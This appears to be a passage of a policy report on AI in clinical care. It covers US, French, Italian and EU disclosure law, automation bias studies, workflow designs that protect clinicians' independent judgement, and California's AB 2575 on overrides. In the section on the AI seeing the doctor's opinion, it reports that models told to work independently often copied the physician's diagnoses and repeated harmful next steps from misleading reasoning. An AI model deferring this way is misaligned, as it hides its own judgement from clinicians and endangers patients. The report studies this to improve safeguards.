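Under SB 1188, a negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 and a knowing one up to $25,000, and a regulator can suspend a license after three or more violations. HB 149 sets penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for violations that can't be corrected. Only the state attorney general can bring a case under HB 149, and the provider first has 60 days to correct the problem. A patient who never received the notice can file a complaint but can't sue under that law.

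California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and the end of a phone call. It also requires instructions for reaching a person, but neither is required once a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption matters most for sole reliance on AI. Legislators added it late, according to the Medical Board of California's August 2024 summary of the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the disclosure duty among existing laws.

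The exemption has a reasonable purpose. A doctor who has corrected a draft takes responsibility for it, just as she would if an assistant had written it, and the exemption gives practices a reason to have someone read the software's output. But suppose a chatbot drafts a letter that explains the Low result and favors surveillance. The urologist reads it in fifteen seconds between appointments and sends it unchanged. The man receives advice that came almost entirely from software, and AB 3030 doesn't entitle him to know. Texas avoids this problem for diagnostic AI by requiring both review and disclosure.

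The French rule comes closest to helping a patient understand a result. It requires the professional to ensure that the patient has been informed about the device and, where appropriate, learns the interpretation that results from it. *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021), a parliamentary amendment, would have required informing the patient beforehand. French Business Law's translation of the article doesn't contain the word "beforehand", so a doctor could perhaps wait until the result arrived before telling the patient about the device. The rule also covers only medical devices, so it probably leaves out general chatbots.

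Fasan (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale nella relazione di cura*, compares the French rule with the Italian bill and says the bill gives AI only an auxiliary role. The enacted Article 7 kept both that role and the right to information, but it doesn't require hospitals to tell patients that AI is auxiliary or that a doctor decides. Another article of the Italian law rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so a hospital might argue that it need not give patients any notice beyond what the AI Act requires. A patient could reply that the right in Article 7 would then mean almost nothing, which seems the better argument.

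### Whether the AI Act reaches medical devices

Ankolekar writes that the AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk AI to give patients clear explanations, and that much medical AI is high-risk. Each claim is roughly right on its own, but the duties to inform and explain apply only to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act. Most medical devices that use AI are high-risk because they are regulated products, not because they are on that list.

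Article 26 requires an organization to inform people when it uses a system on the list to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In health care, the list includes emergency triage, eligibility for public health services, and the pricing of health insurance. It doesn't include software that estimates a cancer patient's risk or detects a tumor on a scan.

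So most AI medical devices fall outside Articles 26 and 86, even though their makers must meet the act's other high-risk requirements. A patient whom triage software places at the back of the emergency queue could have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but the man with prostate cancer has no such right, although the score may affect the rest of his life. The duty in Article 26 doesn't start until December 2027.

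### How human review can weaken a claim to an explanation

If the AI Act doesn't help the man, he might turn to the GDPR, whose safeguards for solely automated decisions include a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out the paradox that when hospitals have a clinician review AI output to protect patients, the decision may no longer count as solely automated, and the patient may lose his legal claim to an explanation.

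The man needs the explanation more if the urologist accepted the Low result without thinking than if she weighed it carefully. But the GDPR would require him to show that she did not really review the result, and for that he would need to know how she used the score, which is the information he was asking for.

California's exemption for reviewed messages has the same effect on notices. In both cases the law treats human review as a substitute for informing the patient, and nobody checks how good the review was. Article 86 of the AI Act is better designed in this respect, because it covers decisions based on a system's output even when they don't rest solely on it. A patient would therefore keep the right to an explanation even if a nurse had approved the triage ranking.

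An explanation of the model might not help the man much even if he had a right to one. Ankolekar gives the example of a radiologist whose software assigns an 87% probability of cancer to a patient's lung nodule and highlights part of the scan. If the patient asks why, the radiologist can repeat the number and point to the highlighted area, but neither shows why the model reached that result. Methods that reconstruct a model's reasoning afterwards can also produce explanations that sound plausible but are wrong.

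The doctor can explain her own reasoning, though. The man could ask her what she would recommend if she had never seen the score, and why. An answer that mentions his PSA, his scans and his fear of incontinence would be some evidence that she had thought about his case. If she can only repeat that the software rated him Low, he learns that her advice may rest on the score alone, and he doesn't need to understand the model to learn this. A good answer doesn't prove independent judgement, because she may have constructed her reasons afterwards, as people often do.

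### Whether doctors should have to disclose every tool

Lawyers disagree about whether doctors already have to tell patients about AI. Fasan (2025), in *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the doctor-patient relationship*, reports I. Glenn Cohen's argument that US informed consent law doesn't require it. Doctors have no duty to list for the patient the training, journal articles and many other sources behind their opinion, and Cohen sees AI as one more such source.

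Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, acknowledge that doctors don't usually discuss with patients the software that reads electrocardiograms or calculates risks by fixed rules. But the legal test is whether a reasonable patient would consider the information material to accepting a service. They see evidence that many patients would think differently about care if they knew AI had guided it. Fasan argues from patients' autonomy that people who don't know about the AI or its reasoning may be unable to bring their own values into the decision.

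Cohen's comparison works well for a drug-interaction alert that a doctor checks against a reference book, but less well for a score that may determine whether a man has surgery, especially when his doctor can't explain how the model produced it. She can examine the reasons given in a journal article and pass them on.

Hospitals also have a practical reason to be selective. If they gave notice of every program that sorts messages, drafts notes or checks prescriptions, patients would receive so many notices that they would probably stop reading them, including the one about the biopsy software. A hospital could instead publish a general list of its AI tools and speak to patients in person only about those whose output could change a diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

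### What notices are likely to achieve

Most people seem to want to be told when AI is used in their care. In one survey that Mello, Char and Xu cite, 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. The share with at least some interest may well be higher, since that figure counts only people who chose "very true". In other surveys they cite, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

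These surveys support notifying patients, but they don't show that it helps. People who want to know about AI may not want a form about it, and the 63% figure doesn't measure whether they would read one or ask a question afterwards. The other figures give a hospital some reason to worry that a notice will alarm people, since many already distrust AI.

An experiment by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, supports that worry. The researchers showed 2,280 participants scenarios in which patients received medical advice, and attributed the same advice to a physician, to AI, or to a physician working with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed AI was involved. This was true even when a physician had supposedly worked with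 the AI, which is roughly the situation an auxiliary-tool notice describes.

The participants judged scenarios rather than their own care, so the effect on real patients could be smaller. The loss of trust also isn't clearly bad, since some distrust is useful if the advice is wrong or the doctor hasn't checked it. But distrust can also lead patients to turn down sound advice because software contributed to it, or to refuse an AI tool that would have found their cancer earlier. A notice that names the doctor's other reasons might reduce the loss of trust more than a general assurance that AI is only an aid, but the experiment didn't test that.

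Neither the surveys nor this experiment tested whether a notice prevents sole reliance. It is doubtful that a simple notice would do much, because it goes to the patient, whereas the doctor is the one who may rely on the tool. For it to change her decision, the patient has to read it and ask about it, and she has to think again. Suppose that half of patients read the notice, a fifth of those ask what the doctor would recommend without the software, and the question makes her look at the case again half of the time. The notice then prompts a second look in

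0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5% of consultations. These shares are invented, but even quite generous ones give a small result. If 80% read it, half of those ask and the doctor always looks again, more than half of consultations are still unaffected.

A notice could also influence the doctor more directly. A urologist who knows her patients have been promised in writing that they will hear about all three treatments may prepare for that conversation, whether or not they ask. To test this, researchers could give urologists some wrong risk scores and compare their recommendations when the patient has received no notice, a one-line notice or the full specimen. If the wrong scores skewed recommendations equally in all three groups, hospitals could still use notices out of respect for patients, but they should stop treating notices as a protection against errors.

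A notice may also move responsibility toward the patient. A doctor's duty of care stays the same when she discloses her use of AI, but a record of the disclosure could help her in a dispute. If the man signed a form without objecting, he might later be told that he had accepted the software, even though he had no way to judge whether the model suited patients like him or whether his urologist had time to check its result. Patients who leave AI to their doctors, like many of those Arbelaez Ossa interviewed, would probably sign without asking questions. To avoid this, a hospital can leave the signature line off the notice and have the urologist record which treatments she discussed and what the man said about his priorities.

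## Interface and workflow designs that keep the clinician's judgement independent

If a urologist has already settled on a treatment because of the software's result, her patient's question comes late. Hospitals and software makers can intervene earlier by changing when she sees the result, what appears beside it and what she must do before acting on it. Each change has a drawback, usually that it takes up her time or leads her to reject some correct advice she would otherwise have followed.

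### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

People tend to stay close to the first number or diagnosis they see, which psychologists call anchoring. To prevent this, a hospital can hide the tool's output until the clinician has recorded her own view. She can then compare the two, and the hospital gets a record of initial decisions that it would otherwise lack. Clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about melanoma, feared that consulting AI before thinking a case through would harm patients.

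Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after answering a case. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, 43 physicians answered each case with conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the program, and then kept or revised those answers. The other 27 gave the program the case and saw its analysis before answering. Both groups could also see a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with the program's, with comments on each.

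Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. With conventional resources alone, the score was 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

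Answering first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The difference grew from 57 seconds to 92 when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. A doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend an extra 19 to 31 minutes.

The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 did well on these cases, so the results don't settle whether the AI should go first. Anchoring on a tool that is usually right raises a doctor's score. The trial therefore measured how much accuracy doctors lose by forming their own judgement first when the tool is good, but not how much doing so protects them against bad advice. It may also slightly overstate the benefit of consulting the AI second. The 75% came from that group's own first answers, so part of their gain could come from looking at the case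 twice.

Evidence that forming a judgement first protects against bad AI advice comes from outside medicine. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers who first wrote down their own response to a classroom problem were less easily misled by the AI. A possible drawback, also noted in the paper, is that people may become attached to their first answer and reject better advice. This could happen to doctors too, and a urologist who has written "surgery" in the chart might be embarrassed to change it.

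Clinicians who form their own opinion first can still be influenced by the tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants' final estimates moved on average about halfway from their independent assessment to the AI's. Someone who had estimated 40% before seeing the AI's 60% would typically end up near 50%. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as good as the pathologist, but not if its estimate is badly wrong.

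### When the AI sees the doctor's opinion

Asking the physician first can also make the AI's opinion less independent. Everett and colleagues instructed their program to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but it often did not. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's supposedly independent list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the program had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

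This makes agreement less reassuring. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, and an independent program agrees with 85% of her right diagnoses and 10% of her wrong ones. When the two agree, the chance that she is right is

(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

Now suppose that the program has read her diagnosis and agrees with 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The chance falls to

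(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 0.85

With these invented rates, a doctor who doesn't know that the program has copied her would feel 96% sure when she should feel 85% sure.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight newer LLMs 61 published hospital cases, sometimes with a clinician's reasoning attached. Expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, partly because they could copy it from the reasoning. When the attached reasoning lacked the correct diagnosis, the models became 5.4 points less likely to list it on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost nothing.

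The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, and on average the models repeated about a third of those that could have killed the patient. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs reduced that share to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain took less computation and recovered the lost accuracy in the three models Lopez and colleagues tried it with. A doctor who wants a second opinion should therefore write "possibly pneumonia, but I'm not sure" instead of "this is pneumonia".

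The simplest solution is for the software to analyze the case before it receives the doctor's assessment, then hide its result until she has entered that assessment, so that neither can anchor the other. ArteraAI Prostate already meets half of this condition, because its model never receives the urologist's opinion.

Patients may also prefer doctors to examine the image alone before using the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 570 people in Germany to imagine eye consultations described in written stories. Participants trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the image. This difference disappeared when the doctor had examined the image alone first. However, the order didn't clearly change whether they would follow the advice.

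### Confidence cues

Another design tells the doctor how far to trust each recommendation, without changing the order of steps. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each received six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal.

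Three LLMs produced the ratings. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that supplied the recommendations was also one of the raters. The light was red if the three models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only if all three were completely confident. For example, if the test accuracy was 90%, ratings of 95%, 92% and 80% would average 89% and turn the light red.

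The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, since both groups saw the same errors and had already been trained. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians with the cues scored about 15 points higher on those cases. But the score covers all six cases, so we can't tell from it how many correct recommendations the cues led physicians to reject. No group had only one of the two cues, so either the traffic light or the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes may have produced the whole gain.

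### When the cue itself is wrong

A cue can fail by showing red beside good advice or by showing orange or green beside bad advice. Suppose the cue turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. How useful it is depends on how often the tool is wrong. The table compares the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, with a hospital whose tool is wrong 10% of the time.

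| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong | 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light on a wrong recommendation | 400 | 80 |
| Red light on a right recommendation | 50 | 90 |
| Share of red lights that are deserved | 89% | 47% |
| Wrong recommendations without a red light | 100 | 20 |

In a hospital, a red light would therefore be wrong more often than right, even though the same cue looks excellent in an experiment. If it led doctors to correct 20 more of the 80 errors it flagged but to drop 25 of the 90 good recommendations it also flagged, patients would be worse off. Doctors might also start to ignore the red light, as they ignore drug alerts after too many false ones.

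The 20 wrong recommendations without a red light could be more dangerous. In this hospital, only about one in 40 recommendations without a red light is wrong, so doctors would soon learn to accept them quickly.

The trial probably also made the cue look more reliable than it would be in practice, because people had planted the errors. A model that would have given the right answer can often detect that someone has altered a recommendation. A natural mistake is harder to detect, because it arises where the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and other models trained on similar text may lack it too. All three could then give the same wrong diagnosis with high confidence. To test this, researchers could repeat the trial with errors that ChatGPT made by itself, and report separately what physicians did when the light was wrong.

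Some evidence suggests that displaying an AI's uncertainty can lead people to reject its good advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked whether prescriptions had been filled with the right drug. Those whose AI displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled drug, even when the AI advised accepting it, than those who had an AI without this display or no AI. But pharmacists tended to over-rely on the AI without the display, especially when it missed an error. A pharmacy might accept some needless rechecks to prevent a dangerous mix-up, but in a clinic, an unnecessary rejection could mean that a patient doesn't get a treatment they need.

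### Making the doctor stop and think

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that require an alternative hypothesis before a diagnosis. Having doctors write down their own view before they see the AI's is also a forcing step. Other steps come after the AI's output, such as a box where the doctor must enter one reason the recommendation might be wrong.

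The same paper describes earlier research in which making users consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The steps that worked best were also the ones users found most frustrating. This is probably unavoidable to some extent, since a step that nobody notices can't interrupt anyone's thinking. (The paper's own experiment concerns writing with AI, so its results say little about clinics.)

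Frustration matters because busy people find ways around such steps. If each alert required a minute of typing, the nurse with 40 sepsis alerts in a shift would type for 40 minutes, and she might be entering "n/a" by the tenth alert. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first in Everett's trial did not follow the instructions, even though they were paid volunteers with a facilitator on the call. A hospital would do better to reserve forced steps for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as surgery, and to have the software enforce the steps.

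### Explanations and critiques

Explanations take less of the doctor's time, but they have a poor record as a safeguard, since heatmaps did not reliably undo the harm from biased models. They may fail because they usually give reasons for accepting the output, so a doctor who reads a well-written case for surveillance is only getting more of the same advice.

An explanation could instead state facts that help a doctor decide when to disregard the tool. For example, ArteraAI Prostate's estimate doesn't use PSA or scans. A urologist can read this beside the result in five seconds and know that she still has to factor them in. This kind of explanation seems more useful than a heatmap, though neither Jabbour's experiment nor the trials above tested it.

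A more radical change is to have the software criticize the doctor's plan without proposing anything itself. Everett and colleagues cite two systems from 1983, one of them called ATTENDING, that commented on a physician's management plan. The doctor has to produce a plan before the software can comment, so she has no recommendation to lean on. The software might then flag that her plan doesn't mention radiotherapy, or that the dose is high for someone with weak kidneys. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* makes a related argument, drawing on the treatment of sepsis, that AI should fit the separate stages of doctors' reasoning and the way they already work.

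Both groups in Everett's trial received critiques along with the AI's own diagnoses, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the critiques. But it does give a rough idea of how a second look can change a finished plan. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's response.

The main risk with an LLM critic is that it will copy the doctor's diagnosis, because it has to read her plan. A model that adopts a wrong diagnosis will probably check whether the details fit it and miss that the diagnosis itself is wrong. Lopez and colleagues also found that models differ widely in how readily they change their answers when there is disagreement, with some doing so easily and others not at all. A critic is useless if it always changes its answer to match the doctor's, but it would waste her time if it kept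 disagreeing when she was right. A hospital could reduce the copying by having one run of the model diagnose the case without the plan and another compare that diagnosis with the doctor's.

A much simpler program could catch some omissions. Checking whether a plan for favorable intermediate-risk prostate cancer mentions all three treatments requires a short list and no machine learning. The program would give the same warning however the urologist argued, but it couldn't assess whether there was a good reason to leave a treatment out.

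### Adding a second reader

Hospitals can also have a second reader check the decision. Whether this helps depends largely on what that reader sees. A reader who sees the PSA, the scans and the pathologist's findings, but not the score or the first opinion, can catch errors that came from the score.

Nurses could help keep a clinician's judgement independent. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulated intensive care unit in which clinicians received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. In one part of the experiment, an accomplice playing the bedside nurse followed a script to challenge the clinician's decision about an unsafe recommendation. A nurse's challenge is closer to real work than a second computer screen is, because hospital staff often question a dose aloud before giving it. This approach depends on nurses feeling able to challenge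 a doctor.

If a second reader takes 20 minutes to review a case, reviewing only the cases where the doctor and the tool disagree, say 15% of them, takes an average of three minutes per patient instead of 20. But this misses every case in which the doctor and the tool make the same mistake. A hospital could estimate how many such mistakes it has by also sending a small random sample of the agreed cases to a second reader.

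Radiology departments that already use double reading could test these arrangements most easily. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence on cognitive bias in breast imaging with AI, and that much of what people expect comes from research on other tasks.

### One recommendation or several options

The designs described so far protect the doctor's judgement about the patient's condition, but they don't stop her from mentioning only one treatment. Showing several options is the natural way to address this, and the FDA's 2022 guidance assumed that doing so reduces automation bias.

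One trial gives this idea some support. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) tested alerts that suggested appropriate alternatives to a doctor's usual choice. Of 402 primary care physicians, 62% chose an alternative when the alert offered two or more, compared with 44% when it offered one, according to *More options, more action*, a summary by trial co-author Collins. Offering more than two brought no further gain, according to Northwestern Medicine's *New Study Could Help Your Doctor Make Smarter Treatment Decisions*. Earlier work, including *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), had suggested that more options make doctors stick with their existing choice.

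The alerts didn't come from AI, though, and all of the alternatives were appropriate. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested what happens when an AI's options are often poor. They asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans, all rated beforehand by five experts. The AI showed each physician either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

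| What the physician saw | Best-rated plan chosen | If physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from poor advice. Its lead was statistically significant only over the format that showed options to avoid, and no format differed significantly from having no AI. The result therefore doesn't establish that one recommendation is better than a list, but it gives hospitals a reason not to assume that a list is safer.

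The list also didn't stop physicians from following the AI. The share who chose the AI's plan was 19 percentage points higher with a single recommendation than without AI. With a list of options, the share who chose one of the listed plans was 23 points higher, whether or not the advice was good. Some physicians found conflicting options confusing, and one complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

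Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation worked because physicians adjusted it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of drugs, and these plans were frequently among the best. This explanation comes from a secondary analysis, but it suggests that the benefit seen in sepsis may not carry over to choices between separate treatments. For the man with prostate cancer, a urologist can't correct a recommendation for surgery with a small adjustment.

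The list also has a different purpose in his case. Experts in the sepsis experiment rated plans by how much they would help the patient, so a list was useful only if it led to a better-rated plan. A list for this man would succeed if he heard about all three treatments, even if his urologist recommended the same one as before. Neither experiment measured whether patients heard about all their options.

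Warnings against particular treatments may narrow the options clinicians consider. When the AI wrongly listed good sepsis treatments as ones to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A prostate cancer tool that displayed "not recommended: radiotherapy" could have a similar effect, and the patient would be unlikely to learn that radiotherapy had been ruled out.

Small details of the screen can also influence doctors. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of changes such as new default choices in hospital software, found that 19 of 24 improved the care they targeted. Defaults work well when designers know which choice is best. In the prostate case, nobody knows which treatment is best until the man has said what he wants, so the order form should list all three with none selected in advance. Surveillance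 should be listed as a full option, since a designer who thinks of it as doing nothing may leave it off.

### Asking about priorities and naming what is missing

A tool that ranks treatments could ask for the patient's priorities first, which would give it the value flexibility that McDougall proposed. Asking first matters for the same reason as having the doctor form an opinion before seeing the tool's. A man who sees surgery at the top of the list before anyone asks him about incontinence may play down his fear of incontinence to fit the recommendation.

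A questionnaire that patients fill in at home would leave more of the appointment for discussion, but few may complete it if the hospital merely offers it. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a randomized trial with more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, only 17% of the patients who could use a chatbot before their appointment did so. Younger patients used it more, which is a problem for prostate cancer because it mostly affects older men. Having a nurse phone patients would probably reach more of them.

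The same trial shows that such a tool needs careful wording. Giving patients access to the chatbot shifted the decisions they reached with their doctors toward the option its advice favoured. A questionnaire isn't meant as advice, but "How important is it to you to get rid of the cancer?" points toward surgery, while "How important is it to avoid unnecessary treatment?" points toward surveillance. The hospital could test both versions on similar groups of men to see whether their answers differ.

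Doctors might also treat the resulting ranking as an instruction. Patients interviewed for *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* thought an AI tool could helpfully remind doctors of something they had missed, such as a kidney problem, but some worried that doctors would feel pressured to follow it. A display that lets the man change his answers and see the ranking change would make it clearer that the ranking depends on them.

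Finally, a tool can state which treatments it did not consider. The prostate program might end with the line "This program did not assess focal therapy or treatments in clinical trials." The statement takes almost no work to add and can't mislead anyone as long as the maker keeps it up to date. Readers may stop noticing it after many reports, though, so it would help to place it in the list of treatments instead of at the bottom of the page. None of the trials described above tested such a statement. To test it, researchers could remove a suitable treatment from a tool's list, add the statement for half of the doctors, and count how many in each group mentioned the missing treatment to the patient.

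### A workflow for the man with prostate cancer

A clinic could combine these designs for the 66-year-old man. In the table, "untested" means that none of the experiments above tested the step, although other researchers may have.

| Step | Tested? | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A nurse phones the man and records what he most wants and fears | Untested | Staff time, and questions that lean toward one treatment |
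| 2. The laboratory analyzes the slide and keeps the result hidden from the urologist | Untested as a separate step | Little, if the urologist prepares on time |
| 3. She reviews his PSA, scans and other illnesses, then records her estimate of his risk and the treatments she considers suitable | Tested on written cases, with no planted errors | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case, and attachment to her first view |
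| 4. The report opens, with the ten-year risk and a list of what the software did not use | Untested | A few seconds |
| 5. If the result would change her view, she writes one reason why it could be wrong | Similar steps tested, but not in this decision | Frustration, and empty answers |
| 6. If her estimate and the result disagree, a second doctor reviews the case without seeing either | Untested | About 20 minutes in those cases |
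| 7. The screen shows surveillance, radiotherapy and surgery, with none selected, and says that the program didn't assess focal therapy | Lists tested, with mixed results; the statement untested | A longer conversation |
| 8. She and the man go through all three, using his answers from step 1 | Untested | Most of the appointment |
| 9. She records which treatments they discussed and why he chose one, and only then can she sign the order | Untested | A minute, and a risk of ticking boxes |

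The workflow has no traffic light. Qazi's result is promising, but it concerns LLM recommendations with planted errors, and before adding a traffic light the hospital would have to find out how often it was wrong about risk scores. The labels Low, Intermediate and High already work somewhat like a traffic light.

Suppose the urologist notices a large tumor on the scan and writes at step 3 that the patient's risk seems higher than usual for his group. The report then comes back Low. In the ordinary workflow, she might have seen "Low" first and looked at the scan with less concern. Here her note contradicts the result, so a radiation oncologist reviews the case and agrees that the biopsy needle may have missed the worst part of the tumor. The patient hears that surveillance is less suitable than the score suggested, and spends most of the appointment comparing surgery with radiotherapy.

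More often the note and the result will agree, and the report will have changed nothing. The urologist may come to see step 3 as a waste of a minute, and the clinic can expect people to start writing "agree" before looking at anything. The clinic could watch for this by checking how long the chart was open and how often the first estimate repeats the risk group the patient was already in.

A clinic that can't manage all nine steps could start with steps 3 and 9. Together they take two or three minutes and need no new AI. The report has to stay closed until the urologist has written something, and the order has to stay unsigned until she has recorded the three treatments. Step 3 guards against a wrong score, and step 9 guards against going straight from a correct score to surveillance.

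## Whether clinicians are free to override the tool

Having the urologist record her own estimate helps only if she is willing to act on it when the software disagrees. An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the tool's output. Most clinical tools allow overrides, and AB 1979 requires California hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. But even when a doctor or nurse is allowed to override a tool, doing so may take too long or put her job at risk.

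### Why a right to override may go unused

Suppose a nurse gets 40 sepsis alerts in a shift and needs about five seconds to accept each one. If her hospital requires a written reason for every alert she declines, and each reason takes two minutes to write, declining 12 alerts adds 24 minutes of writing to the time she needs to examine the patients. The hospital may want to keep written reasons because they help anyone who later reviews the decision. In that case, it could also require reasons for some acceptances, so that agreeing isn't always quicker.

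Employers may also set targets for how often staff follow a tool. If a target is higher than the tool's accuracy, staff can meet it only by following some wrong advice. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and the target is 95%. A nurse who judged every alert perfectly would accept only 90% and miss the target. To meet it, she would have to follow wrong advice on five of every 100 alerts.

Some health employers already use software to rate their staff. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, a Kaiser Permanente worker who answers patients' calls and whose hoarse voice has made her struggle with software that scores her empathy. Staff rated this way may expect their employer to count their overrides too, though Pillion's case doesn't involve an override.

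Clinicians may also fear blame. If the nurse declines an alert and the patient gets worse, the record shows the warning and her decision to dismiss it. If she accepts a false alert and the patient reacts badly to an antibiotic, she can at least say she followed the hospital's system.

*AB 2575* (2026), a California Assembly analysis of a bill on overrides, includes a statement by the bill's author, Liz Ortega, that employers pressure health workers to defer to AI. The Assembly member gives no figures, so her statement doesn't show how common this pressure is.

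### What AB 2575 would have done

Ortega's bill would have protected clinicians who override a CDSS and limited other parties' ability to blame those who don't. Legislators changed it considerably between April and August 2026. The table compares the version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) with the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026).

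| Subject | April 9 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to staff | Details of each tool and a statement that they may override it | None |
| Retaliation by employers | Banned if it is based on a worker's override of, or compliance with, technology | Banned if it is based *solely* on a worker's override of, or reliance on, a CDSS |
| Blaming a worker's failure to override | Developers and users of AI may not claim that it ends their own liability | The same for those who develop, modify, select or deploy a CDSS, except in malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians |

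Under the April version, new staff would have received the notice when they joined, and existing staff at least 90 days before the hospital first used a new tool. The notice would also have described the tool's inputs, known risks and validation. That might have helped, because a nurse who doesn't know that a score comes from AI has little reason to question it, but it would not have given her more time to question it.

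The final version would have let a worker complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law. The Commissioner could have ordered temporary relief during an investigation and issued citations. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept a tool's output.

The liability clause in AB 2575 concerned an argument that lawyers call superseding cause. The defendant accepts that it may have been at fault but claims that a later event broke the link between that fault and the patient's injury. A software company could argue that a nurse should have noticed the tool's error, and that her failure to override the tool ended the company's responsibility. California law already stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have stopped them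 from putting all the blame on the person who trusted the AI.

Suppose a patient's injury is worth $1 million in damages, and a jury considers the developer 70% responsible and the nurse 30%. If the superseding-cause argument succeeded, the developer would owe nothing. Under AB 2575, the developer could still have shown that the nurse was partly at fault, but it would have owed about $700,000 (leaving aside rules that can make one defendant cover another's share).

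This argument helps a hospital less when the nurse is its employee, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence. The clause would therefore have mattered most to software companies and to hospitals whose doctors work independently.

Even without the bill, the argument might fail. Courts usually reserve superseding cause for events that a defendant could not reasonably have foreseen, and a developer that has read the research on automation bias can foresee that some clinicians will follow wrong advice. But each patient who sued would have to win that point separately, possibly after years of litigation.

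### The nurses' case and the hospitals' case

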